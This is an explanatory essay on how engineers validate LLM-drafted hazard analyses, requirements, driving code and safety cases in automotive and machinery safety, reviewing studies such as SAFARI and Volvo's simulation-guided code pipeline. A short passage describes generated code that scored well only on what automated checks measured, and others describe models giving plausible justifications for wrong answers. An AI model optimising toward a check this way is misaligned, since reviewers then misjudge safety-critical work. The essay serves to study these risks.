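# Human validation of LLM-generated artefacts in safety-critical engineering

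## Generated engineering artefacts and the people who check them

Engineering is safety-critical when a fault in the product, such as a car, train, aircraft or nuclear plant, can injure or kill people. Before the product is built, engineers write lists of hazards, requirements, program code, test plans and arguments that the result is safe. Each of these work products is called an artefact. In the past few years, engineers have begun to draft artefacts with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generates text and code from a written prompt. Someone then has to decide whether the draft is fit to use.

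An error in a single engineering artefact can have serious consequences. In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 cars in the United States because of a faulty change to their brake software. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), the fault affected driving modes that slow the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. If the driver coasted downhill in one of these modes for at least 90 seconds without braking, pressing the brake pedal could then produce no brake pressure. The driver got no warning. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none of which caused injuries. In mid-July NHTSA was still urging owners to install the fix, which about 1,000 cars lacked. The recall report doesn't mention AI, and people have always been able to make this kind of mistake. But models can now draft such artefacts quickly and in large numbers, which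 raises the question of whether the people who check them can keep up.

### One braking requirement, from hazard to safety case

Car makers follow ISO 26262, a standard for managing the risks from malfunctioning electronics. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the early steps of that standard to an ordinary brake system with antilock brakes. The study came out years before anyone drafted such documents with an LLM, so it is a good record of what each artefact looks like when people write it.

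The analysts began by listing nine hazards, the dangerous things a vehicle might do. These included the car slowing too little and the driver losing control of its forward motion. They rated both ASIL D, the strictest risk rating. An LLM can draft this sort of list easily. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 listed 13 possible losses for an automatic emergency braking system, from the death of a pedestrian to whiplash after needless braking. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFARI* that models are worse at rating risk than at describing it. If a rating is too low, all the work that follows from it is held to a weaker standard. A missing hazard is worse, because nobody writes a goal, requirement or test for it, and most later checks only compare one document with the one before. Reviewers also have no set of correct answers to check against. In the brake study,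 the analysts never agreed on how well a driver could control the car during one hazard, unintended propulsion.

Becker and colleagues derived a single safety goal from the two braking hazards: to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. The goal keeps the hazards' rating and covers braking that falls short of what the driver *or another vehicle system* has commanded. An LLM could write an equally fluent version that mentions only the driver, and every requirement derived from it would then omit automatic emergency braking.

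A requirement turns the goal into something a programmer can build. The analysts found that braking might fall short because of the antilock function, which releases pressure at a wheel to stop it from locking. If wheel-speed readings stop arriving, the software may repeat its last command and keep releasing pressure. Under one of the study's 198 requirements, which covers faults of this kind, the system must test its critical signals, including wheel speeds, and switch to a safe state within a set number of milliseconds if a test fails. (A safe state might mean turning off the antilock function and warning the driver.) The study left the number open because the brake system was generic. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) uses an LLM to draft requirements from retrieved standards and system documents. But an LLM can also fill in the missing number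 with a plausible one, and a reader could not tell from the requirement that no analysis supports it. The programmer and the tester would then both rely on that number.

Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, describe a typical workflow for generating code. An LLM condenses the requirements into a formal model, engineers check the model for completeness and compliance, and an LLM then generates code, usually for a simulator first and for the car later. The attraction is speed. Based on initial results for automated emergency braking, *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) estimates that the time spent on innovation and testing could fall from hours or days to about a minute. The estimate does not cover the time a careful reviewer needs. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*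 (2026) lists invented signals and broken interfaces among the errors in directly generated logic. A compiler or an interface check will often catch those, but neither will detect code that treats an old wheel-speed reading as a fresh one, since such code is valid.

That leaves the checking to the tests. In the brake study's example, a driver brakes hard at over 100 km/h while engineers inject a fault, such as a short circuit in a wheel-speed sensor or a false command to open the release valves. The car passes if it still brakes adequately, moves to a safe state and alerts the driver. LLMs can draft test scenarios too, often from the text of regulations. But a test drafted from a wrong requirement will pass code with the same error, and if one model writes both the code and the test, it may misinterpret the requirement the same way in both, so the test passes. Tests also miss faults that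 appear only in conditions nobody thought to try. Volvo's engineers, for example, would have seen nothing wrong with the recalled software if they had tested it on a hill and braked after one minute.

The last artefact is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that the system is acceptably safe. Traceability matters most here because recorded links let a reader follow each claim back to its requirement and its hazard. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), surveyed 14 works on using LLMs for such arguments and found that only eight described any study of whether the method worked. Several of these studies tested whether a model could reproduce small examples from academic papers, which might have been in its training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that, as of May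 2025, there was no evidence that LLMs' ability extends to full safety arguments in any domain. Models have improved since, but the weaknesses in those studies' design remain. An error in the safety case is also the least likely to be discovered, because the system is released straight after this step.

### Verification and validation

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Suppose a braking requirement allows a car 500 milliseconds to reach a safe state, but the car needs to reach it within 100. Code that takes 400 milliseconds meets the requirement and passes verification, but it is still dangerous.

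Machines can do much of the verification because they have a specification to compare the artefact against. Validation needs someone who knows about brakes, roads and drivers and is willing to doubt the specification. People can easily forget this when a tool reports that every check has passed.

### Where a person can stand

"Human in the loop" means that a person must review, correct or approve an output before anyone uses it. That person can be placed at any of at least four points in the process, and the term doesn't distinguish between them.

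A person can write the specification, which is the requirement or prompt the model works from. An engineer has the most influence at this stage, and a mistake here affects the most later work. A person can instead choose the best of several generated versions. Comparing five versions is easier than judging a single draft on its own, but it doesn't help if all five fail to handle the missing wheel-speed reading.

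Most people take human validation to mean reviewing each output, which is the most laborious approach. Aleti and colleagues argue that this will not last, because agents produce too much for anyone to inspect and trying to do so causes fatigue. They propose that developers inspect evidence instead of raw output, such as whether the result meets its requirements and where the system is uncertain. They seem right about the volume, but how far the evidence can be trusted depends largely on its source. A test run or a mathematical proof is evidence about the code, but a model's own summary of why its code is sound is another generated artefact that someone has to check.

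The fourth place is approval for release. The approver takes responsibility for the whole product but usually works from summaries, and so can know little more than what the reviews and tests have shown.

When a model drafts an artefact, the engineer's job changes from writing to supervising, and nobody knows how well people supervise this kind of work. This is Graydon and Lehman's main objection to the common argument that automation must help because people make mistakes. They argue that the thinking was always the hard part, and that a finished-looking draft may tempt people to cut it short. They also ask what the fair comparison is, since an engineer with a good checklist of known weaknesses in safety arguments might do as well as an engineer with an LLM, and at lower risk.

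### What happens to a correction

A reviewer who finds an error in a draft can correct that draft, but improving later drafts depends on the feedback loop. This is the path by which the result of a check changes later outputs or the process that produces them.

The quickest loop involves no person. An oracle, which is any test, simulator or solver that can determine whether an output is acceptable, returns its result to the model, which tries again within the same run. Engineers may see only the version that passed, and the output drifts toward whatever the oracle measures. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant at the car supplier AUMOVIO that uses automotive rule checks internally. Developers can run the same checks themselves. The assistant's code scored better than code the company's engineers had written and shipped, but the difference reflected what the checks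 measured rather than better quality.

If an engineer repairs a draft without recording the correction, later drafts can repeat the mistake. An engineer who notices that drafts keep omitting the case of missing sensor readings can, without changing the model itself, add a rule to the prompt or a corrected requirement for the model to imitate. Wu and colleagues used examples this way, giving each model three worked cases from earlier expert analyses.

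A company can also train a model on work that its engineers have accepted. Petrovic and colleagues report that car companies tend to prefer smaller models that they can run in-house and tailor to their own data, because their requirements are confidential. The risk of training on accepted work is that the model also learns to produce any errors the reviewers let through.

Acceptance records show how many drafts engineers accept and how heavily they edit them. These records don't change any output directly, but managers use them to judge the tool and perhaps to decide how much review it still needs. A 95% acceptance rate could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the engineers have stopped reading them. To find out which, someone has to recheck a sample of the accepted work, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

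### Trust and reliance

Whether reviewers keep reading is usually discussed as a matter of trust, but the term is often left undefined. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 papers on trust in LLMs for software engineering and found that only five defined it. They also reviewed 70 papers from other fields, surveyed 25 practitioners and proposed their own definitions. They define trust as a person's willingness to rely on a system's output under uncertainty, in the belief that the system is capable and reliable and serves that person's aims. Trustworthiness is the quality in the system that would justify this trust. Distrust is an active expectation of failure, rather than just a lack of trust. Trust and trustworthiness often diverge, since people can trust a bad system or refuse a good one, yet 60% of the practitioners surveyed either struggled to separate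 the two concepts or saw no difference.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the output is for the task, so an engineer might reasonably trust a model with routine code but distrust it with a risk rating. Reliance, unlike trust, is an action. An engineer relies on a draft by using it. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that the engineer would have rejected after adequate checking. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement.

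The survey by Khati and colleagues gives some reason not to measure reliance on a tool by asking people how much they trust it. Stated trust was 52.9% for generated code, 75% for generated tests and 54.5% for program repair. Those figures correspond to 9 of 17 people, 6 of 8 and 6 of 11, or 21 of 36 answers in all. 80.6% said they often review generated code, which fits 29 of the same 36 answers. If that reading is right, at least 14 answers came from people who said they trusted the model and often checked its work anyway.

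Such a gap can arise simply because a company requires review, whatever the reviewer thinks of the tool. Conversely, a sceptical engineer with a deadline may approve a draft after a glance. Some people do let trust replace checking. Several respondents, mostly novices, measured their trust by how readily they would accept output without careful scrutiny. Another took trust to mean feeling comfortable putting generated code into a review packet without verifying it first. This leaves the checking to a colleague, who may assume that someone has already done it.

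This evidence is weak because students made up 40% of the sample, and how often people say they review is a poor guide to how well they do it. Still, it is enough to show that a survey of trust cannot replace observing what reviewers do.

### Why generated drafts are hard to review

Engineers have used automatic code generators for decades. A conventional generator, such as one that turns a control diagram into C code, applies fixed rules, so the same diagram gives the same code. Engineers can study how the generator behaves and collect evidence that it is fit for its purpose, a process known as tool qualification. An LLM is much harder to qualify this way because the same prompt may produce different code each time, and a review of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

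Fluency makes LLM output harder to review. Reviewers of human work often take clumsy writing as a sign that the author was unsure, but an LLM writes smoothly whether or not the content is right. Graydon and Lehman give the example of an AI overview that Google returned for a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stood for programmable electronic systems. The overview described claims, evidence and argument competently enough, but it expanded the abbreviation as personal protective equipment and discussed masks, gloves and full body suits.

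Errors in generated brake software can be hard to spot. Practitioners told Khati and colleagues about generated repairs that made no sense but came with reasonable-sounding justifications. If a repair to brake software comes with such a justification, the reviewer has to set it aside and work out from the code alone what the brakes will do when the wheel-speed readings stop.

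## Hazard analysis and the need for expert review

Car makers find and rate hazards through a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 places before any design work. LLMs can draft every part of a HARA, but the analysis relies heavily on judgement, so reviewers can rarely settle a dispute by running a test.

### From malfunction to risk rating

A HARA starts from the item definition, a short description of what a function does and how it interacts with the driver and its surroundings. Engineers then ask how the function could go wrong, often using guide words. "Omission" means that the function fails to act when it should, and "commission" means that it acts when it shouldn't, such as when a car's drive system causes unintended acceleration.

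A malfunction has no rating by itself, because the same surge of power may be harmless on an empty road and deadly at a crossing. Engineers therefore combine each malfunction with different driving situations. Each combination is a hazardous event, which they rate on three scales:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. S3 covers injuries that may well be fatal.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the driving situation comes up. E4 situations occur on almost every drive.
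- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. As a guide, C1 means that at least 99% of people could do so, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

A table in ISO 26262 turns the three ratings into an ASIL, from A (the least strict) to D. The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives ASIL D. Each step down on any of the scales, as far as S1, E1 or C1, lowers the result by one level. An event rated S3, E2 and C2 is three steps below the worst combination, for example, so it gets ASIL A. Anything lower than that is QM (quality management), which means that the standard requires no safety measures beyond ordinary quality processes.

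Suppose a car is slowing for a crossing in town when its drive system pushes it forwards, towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die, so the severity is S3. Drivers slow down for crossings on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. If the engineers expect 3% of drivers to react too late, controllability is C2 and the event gets ASIL C. If they expect only 0.5%, controllability is C1 and the event gets ASIL B. They would need trials with hundreds of drivers to tell those figures apart, so they usually rely on experience.

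All later work inherits this rating, which affects what the engineers must achieve. For example, ISO 26262's target for the share of hardware failures that cannot violate the safety goal on their own is 97% at ASIL C but only 90% at ASIL B. If the engineers chose C1 by mistake, all the later documents would use ASIL B, and someone reviewing them would find no inconsistency.

### Plausible descriptions and poor ratings

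SAFARI, the September 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how well LLMs perform hazard analysis. It contains 3,000 anonymised cases from real car projects. All concern one class of malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, but they differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and other traffic. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers reviewed each case independently, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

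For each of 1,000 test cases, nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to describe the hazardous event, the harm and the people at risk, and then rate the risk.

A tenth model scored the descriptions against the experts' versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.200 for reproducing the chain of events in its setting. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road that surges forwards and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front. This accident is plausible, but the description omits the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver could have stopped. Wu and colleagues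 conclude that models generally describe hazardous events well, which seems too favourable given the low scores for the chain of events.

The ratings were worse. The main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each rating, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. For ASIL C, for example, precision (P) is the share of the cases a model rated C that the experts also rated C, and recall (R) is the share of the experts' C cases that the model also rated C. The F1 score for that rating is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. If 60% of cases were QM, a program that always answered QM would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 over four ratings would be 0.19.

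GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, at 0.261, and agreed with the experts in 41.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues also tested a simple program with a few fixed rules. It scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability it beat 13 of the 18, even though its rule considered only whether the car had a driver and whether the other road user was within a set distance, and could output only C0 or C2.

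The most dangerous error is to mark a real hazard as QM, since nobody then has to write a safety goal for it. With worked examples alone (few-shot prompting), the models did this to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A to C. When Wu and colleagues then asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), the share rose to 41.0%. For cases rated ASIL C, the highest rating in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

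At least six of the nine models agreed with the experts more often when they wrote out their reasoning, probably because they answered QM more often in a data set that leans heavily towards QM. A company that chose its prompts by accuracy alone could therefore have picked the more dangerous ones. Its reviewers would also have received a written justification with each wrong rating.

Wu and colleagues recommend concentrating expert review on the details of the driving situation and on controllability, where the best macro-F1 was 0.216, compared with 0.514 for severity. In one of their cases, which resembles the crossing example above, a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing at 40 km/h. At that speed the car would take about three seconds to cover the distance. The experts chose C1, which gives ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. This mistake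 would waste money rather than endanger anyone, but reviewers also have to watch for ratings that are too low. Focusing review this way is sensible, but it leaves engineers with the part of a HARA that takes the most thought, so they may save less time than the speed of drafting suggests.

The benchmark covers only one class of malfunction, so models might do better or worse on steering or brake faults. It has no ASIL D cases, although Becker and colleagues gave that rating to both of their braking hazards. It may also be unusually hard, because unintended propulsion is the hazard whose controllability Becker's analysts could never agree on.

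Some of the experts' "correct" answers are also judgement calls, since the two reviewers agreed on about 90% of their annotations before the senior engineer stepped in. That figure covers all the fields, so disagreement about controllability may have been higher. The reviewers were also checking existing analyses rather than rating each case from scratch, which probably increased agreement. Still, disagreement over a tenth of the annotations can hardly explain such low scores.

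### Reviewing the finished analysis or every step

The first attempts to automate HARA mostly avoided these ratings. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) built a chain of six GPT-4 prompts at Volvo Cars and the University of Gothenburg to speed up HARA, which engineers may have to repeat whenever self-driving software changes. Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), places this work in a longer effort that also covers generated driving code, which Volvo Cars tests in simulation before people review it.

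The chain needed only an item definition as input. The first prompt listed malfunctions, and the second produced 20 road layouts. A script paired the malfunctions with the layouts, and the third prompt expanded each pair into a hazardous event. The fourth rated each event's severity and gave a reason, the fifth wrote safety goals for every event above S0, and the last picked 20 representative events. None of the prompts rated exposure or controllability, so the chain couldn't produce an ASIL. It took less than a day, not counting the review. The team called the result a "version zero" for engineers to correct and extend.

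Reviewers' comments shaped the chain. The first reviewers were the researchers themselves, some of whom had carried out HARAs before. They started with a simple request and added detail wherever the output was wrong, until the instructions grew too long and they had to split the task. When they asked GPT-4 to define terms such as "hazard" and "severity", its answers were wrong or too general, so they put definitions into the prompts. They added instructions for estimating positions and impact speeds. They also paired malfunctions with scenarios outside the model, because that step requires completeness rather than creativity.

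Sometimes they asked GPT-4 why it had made a mistake and added the answer to the next prompt, and they did not see the same mistake again. A model's explanation of its own error may not identify the true cause, but here it only had to lead to a better prompt. All of these corrections improved later drafts as well as the one under review.

For *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), the team next gave a generated hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to nine outside safety experts from three companies, each with at least five years' experience. The experts received the normal review checklist and weren't told whether a person or an AI had done the analysis, which kept their opinions of AI out of the review. The team revised the prompts and steps again based on their comments, then tried the revised chain on a real company function with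 that company's in-house LLM.

The choice of test function also mattered. When the team asked GPT-4 for a HARA of automatic emergency braking without describing the function, it produced hazards at the right level of detail. It failed when they asked the same about a newer function that steers around obstacles. Plenty of material about emergency braking is public, so GPT-4 may have drawn on analyses in its training data. The team therefore used the newer function in their tests and warned against using well-known public examples to compare models.

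One weakness of this design is that people see only the finished table. If the first prompt misses a malfunction, the other five can't recover it, and the reviewer gets a long list of well-written events with no visible gap. The team kept people out until the end because users in earlier studies had guided the model as it worked, which made it hard to know how much of the result was the model's own. That matters in an experiment, but a company mainly cares whether the final analysis is right. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has since built a hazard identification tool in which engineers lead the work and check it at set points.

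### What reviewers accept in STPA

HARA looks for malfunctions, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases, and it has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
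3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is given at all, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action or hazard could come about.

For example, braking during take-off is an unsafe control action for an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes. In one possible loss scenario, the brakes engage because a faulty signal indicates that the plane has landed.

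Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues note in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that an STPA of a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. This volume is a reason to use an LLM, but the early results were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had an analyst question a model about the causes of hazards in a simple water heater. Fewer than half of the answers were both correct and useful, and they got worse as the system became more complex. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and Sujan had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA on their own, and both showed weaknesses.

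Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the first two steps to people. Their software then gives GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and an image of the control structure, and prompts it for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. An engineer dismisses the bad ones and adds any that are missing. To test the software, the team generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked people familiar with STPA to judge them. The judges marked 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They marked 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

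The second figure is questionable. The team had taken its list of hazards from a handbook chapter that also uses examples from other systems, so the list included a satellite that can't collect data and a nuclear plant that releases dangerous material. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were linked to hazards from these other examples. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which is unrelated to wheel brakes. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the team had defined an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system. Counting those 22 as errors would lower the success rate to 54%.

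Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the scenarios by noting that STPA allows a scenario to be linked to a hazard without an unsafe control action, but the hazard still has to belong to the system. More likely, the judges asked whether each sentence made sense and not whether it was about the brakes. The unsafe control actions did not have this problem because each had to name a command from the diagram.

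Even a sound acceptance rate would not account for hazards the model missed, because reviewers can only accept or reject what is on the list. A model can help find gaps in people's work, though. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also had the LLM link hazards to losses in five handbook examples. It found every link in the handbook and suggested others. One of these connected needless radiation exposure of a bystander to physical injury of a patient or bystander, a link that clearly belongs in the handbook but is missing from it. Suggestions like this are quick to check, since the engineer only has to look at two short statements.

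### Hazards in the tool and its user

In the wheel-brake test, people supplied hazards from the wrong systems, a model used them and the judges accepted the results. An STPA of the brakes would not reveal these errors, because it doesn't cover the people and software that produce the analysis. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* described an STPA tool whose developers, at Iowa State University, had applied STPA to the tool itself, an approach they call meta-STPA.

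In their tool, an LLM drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four empty slots for each control action, one for each way it can be unsafe. The LLM must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the slots come from the LLM's draft of the control structure, so a controller missing from that draft gets none. The approach also gives reviewers a lot to read. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable.

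Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording or a constraint with no one named as responsible. If they find errors, an export gate stops the tool from producing a PDF or emailing the report, although the engineer can still read and repair the draft. The engineer can override the gate by giving a written reason, which the tool keeps.

The meta-STPA treats the LLM, the checks, the gate and the engineer as controllers in one system. Overriding the gate is therefore a control action, and it is unsafe if the engineer releases a report with unresolved errors. Other hazards include unnoticed changes in model version between runs and tampering with the system description to steer the analysis. The team turned these findings into eight governance rules and tied each to a specific part of the code.

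They then tested whether models would arrive at the same eight governance rules from a description of the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found all eight, while a weaker pair of models found three. In a separate test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, a set of 21 drafting rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight governance rules made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because a single request involves no export or override. Nobody has yet tested whether the gate changes what engineers do. No practising safety engineers scored the analyses, so the evidence of their quality comes from the developers' own criteria.

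One drafting rule requires every safety constraint to contain something measurable, such as a warning "within 200ms". This prevents empty statements, but it could do harm by encouraging made-up numbers, as with the missing time limit in the braking requirement. In the tool's analysis of itself, all 156 constraints had a measurable condition, but 38 cited no source.

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, address this problem for medical devices, whose makers must keep a risk file up to date as the software changes and complaints come in. They propose that each generated entry list its sources, assumptions and any warnings about weak support. A qualified reviewer would accept, reject, edit, merge or split the entry and record the reason for any important decision.

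Their example is an infusion pump with new software for detecting a blocked tube. The LLM suggests that a late alarm could leave a patient with too little medicine. The reviewer merges this with an existing entry about blockages, and notes that the change in alarm timing adds a new cause and affects an earlier test. If the software changed again, the system would retrieve the entry and the note. The next reviewer would know why a colleague made the decision, which a bare approval doesn't show.

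The system proposed by Gangopadhyay and colleagues has not yet been evaluated. Their survey of 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering found that 26 only discussed ideas and another 38 relied mainly on prompting. They plan to compare their system with simpler ones on unpublished or newly built cases and to measure how much time the experts need. They say that listing more hazards should count as success only if the expert review also improves, which is a better standard than an acceptance rate.

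### Whose competence is it?

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A psychologist found that it was reacting to small movements by questioners who knew the answer. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, uses the name for a model that gives correct-looking answers without solving the problem, and presents expert oversight as a remedy, although experts can also give the model cues.

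The study used the free version of ChatGPT to assess motorised gates, driverless transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses. The machinery equivalent of the ASIL is the required performance level, which runs from "a" (lowest) to "e". It depends on three factors, each with two possible values: how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. For a gate that could seriously injure someone who is rarely near it, the level is "c" if the person could normally avoid the gate and "d" if not.

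All four cases already had published levels. Experts compared ChatGPT's answers with them and gave feedback on any difference. Depending on the fault, they improved the input data, the list of hazards or the risk estimates. They repeated this until the answers matched in all four cases, which Iyenghar reports took two rounds. The experts rated the results an average of 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for saving time.

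The complete agreement is weak evidence of ChatGPT's ability, because the procedure ended only when the answers agreed. With two values for each factor, telling the model that it has misjudged whether a worker could escape nearly tells it the correct value. Engineers assessing a new machine have no published level to compare with, so they wouldn't know when to stop. ChatGPT's first answers, before any feedback, are better evidence of what it can do alone. The workflow may still be useful, since an expert might work faster with ChatGPT. ChatGPT also suggested scenarios that the published cases lacked, and experts can judge those on their merits.

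Even the published answers are open to dispute. When a printing press's guard is open, one safety function lets the press move only while the operator holds down a button. The reference report that Iyenghar used gives this function level "c", because the press moves slowly enough for the operator to get clear. The product standard for printing presses requires "d". If the experts had worked from the product standard, they would have kept correcting ChatGPT until it answered "d", and the study would have reported the same complete agreement.

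## Simulation before human review of driving software at Volvo Cars

Engineers can safely run driving software in a simulator to see how it behaves, which they can't do with a hazard analysis. The Volvo Cars group that automated HARA with GPT-4 used this approach in a later project. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson et al., 2025) describes a pipeline in which an LLM writes the software, a simulator tests it in traffic, and an engineer reads it only afterwards. This should spare reviewers from studying code that causes a crash in the first simulated scenario.

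The code is an early sketch of a driving function, meant to make the function's written description precise enough to run. It is in Python, which is unsuitable for the final software, and never goes into a car. Watching the code run can reveal gaps and contradictions in the description. The engineer then attaches the chosen code to the description for the teams that do the later work. The group tried the pipeline only as a prototype, not in a production project.

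### From a written description to a tested controller

The main example is a function that avoids collisions by changing lane. A self-driving car is keeping to its lane when another car cuts in and brakes, too close for braking alone to prevent a crash. The function has to steer into another lane without asking the driver. As in its HARA work, the group chose a function that has little public material about it, but it also tried adaptive cruise control, which matches a car's speed to that of the vehicle in front.

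The pipeline works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a description of the function, files that define the traffic scenarios, and the criteria for passing. The description tells the LLM to prefer the left lane and defines "time to collision", a measure of how close a crash is. The engineer may not supply any existing code.
2. The first prompt combines the description with instructions for reading the positions and speeds of vehicles in the simulator. From this, the LLM writes a controller, the program that decides when to change lane.
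3. An open-source simulator called esmini, which the company also uses to check other driving functions, runs the controller through seven scenarios.
4. A script turns the simulator's logs into plain sentences, because the LLM could not reliably interpret tables of numbers. One such sentence told the LLM that its car had hit the overtaking car after 13.3 seconds, at 33.33 m/s (120 km/h).
5. If the controller fails a test, a correction prompt gives the LLM its own code, a description of the scenarios, the test results and the original task, and asks for a better version.
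6. The pipeline keeps the version that passes the most tests. It can also start again from nothing, which gives the LLM a chance to try a different strategy.
7. The engineer receives the best version with its logs, an animation of each scenario and the test report, and decides whether the code is ready for a final review.

The seven scenarios test both whether the car swerves when it should and whether it stays put when it should:

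| Test | Traffic | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | At 120, 80 and 40 km/h, a car cuts in and brakes | Change lane |
| 4 | The same at 108 km/h, with a stationary car further along the left lane | Change lane and avoid both cars |
| 5 | The same at 108 km/h, with a car alongside in the left lane | Change lane and avoid both cars |
| 6 | Empty road | Stay in lane |
| 7 | A car passes in the opposite direction | Stay in lane |

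The first five tests are hard because the car that cuts in is only 0.4 seconds ahead when it brakes, less than the 0.75 seconds that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping assumes a skilled driver needs to start reacting. The group also held the self-driving car at a constant speed, so it could not brake to make up for a late manoeuvre. The self-driving car must stay on the road in every test.

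### Forty versions from GPT-4

The group started the pipeline 20 times with GPT-4 and allowed one correction per start, which gave 40 versions. Each start took less than three minutes, including the simulations. The third version passed six of the seven tests. Version 26 was the first to pass all seven. It was the corrected version of the 13th start's initial draft, which had passed four. Elsewhere in the paper, Nouri and colleagues count a second success, a first draft that needed no correction. At least 38 of the 40 versions therefore failed.

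Most corrections did not help. Six of the 20 broke code that had previously run, leaving three versions that could not run and three that crashed in some scenarios. Of the remaining 14, only five passed more tests than the draft they replaced. The paper's reported average improvement of 9.2% from correction leaves out the six broken versions. The figure fits a net gain of nine passes out of a possible 98 (14 versions with seven tests each), with 13 passes gained by the five better versions and four lost by the other nine. If each broken version also lost at least one pass, the net gain over all 20 corrections was at most three passes.

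A bad correction does little harm because the pipeline keeps the earlier version, but it uses time that could have gone to a fresh start. Correction is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than a fresh start. The best evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, where GPT-4 succeeded with 6 of 20 first drafts (30%) and 5 of 14 corrections (36%). That difference is too small to show that correcting is better.

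These pass rates are also out of date. The GPT-4 version that the group names in a companion study dates from April 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The five smaller open models in the comparison, which included versions of DeepSeek and Mistral, never produced a successful lane-changing controller. A current model would probably pass the seven tests far more often, but the group has not reported repeating the experiment. The summary chapters of Nouri's thesis, from August 2026, include the 2025 results but no pass rates for newer models.

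The thesis also describes a follow-up study in which 29 people from car makers, suppliers and consultancies saw a larger framework that combines the code pipeline with hazard analysis and monitoring of cars on the road. Nouri proposes there that engineers should replace some written descriptions with code, because, unlike text, code can be tested in a simulator. *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (2025) presents a related proof of concept for generating driver-assistance code, and concludes that the method's usefulness depended mainly on splitting the problem into simple steps that engineers could verify.

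### What passing seven tests proves

The main weakness of the experiment is that the group used the same seven tests to choose the best version and to judge it, which a stronger model would not change. Suppose that a flawed controller has a 2% chance of passing all seven, perhaps because it reacts at a distance that happens to suit the tested speeds. If the group tests 40 such controllers, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. One or two successes in 40 is close to what luck would produce, so the test results can't establish that version 26 is a good controller, though it may be.

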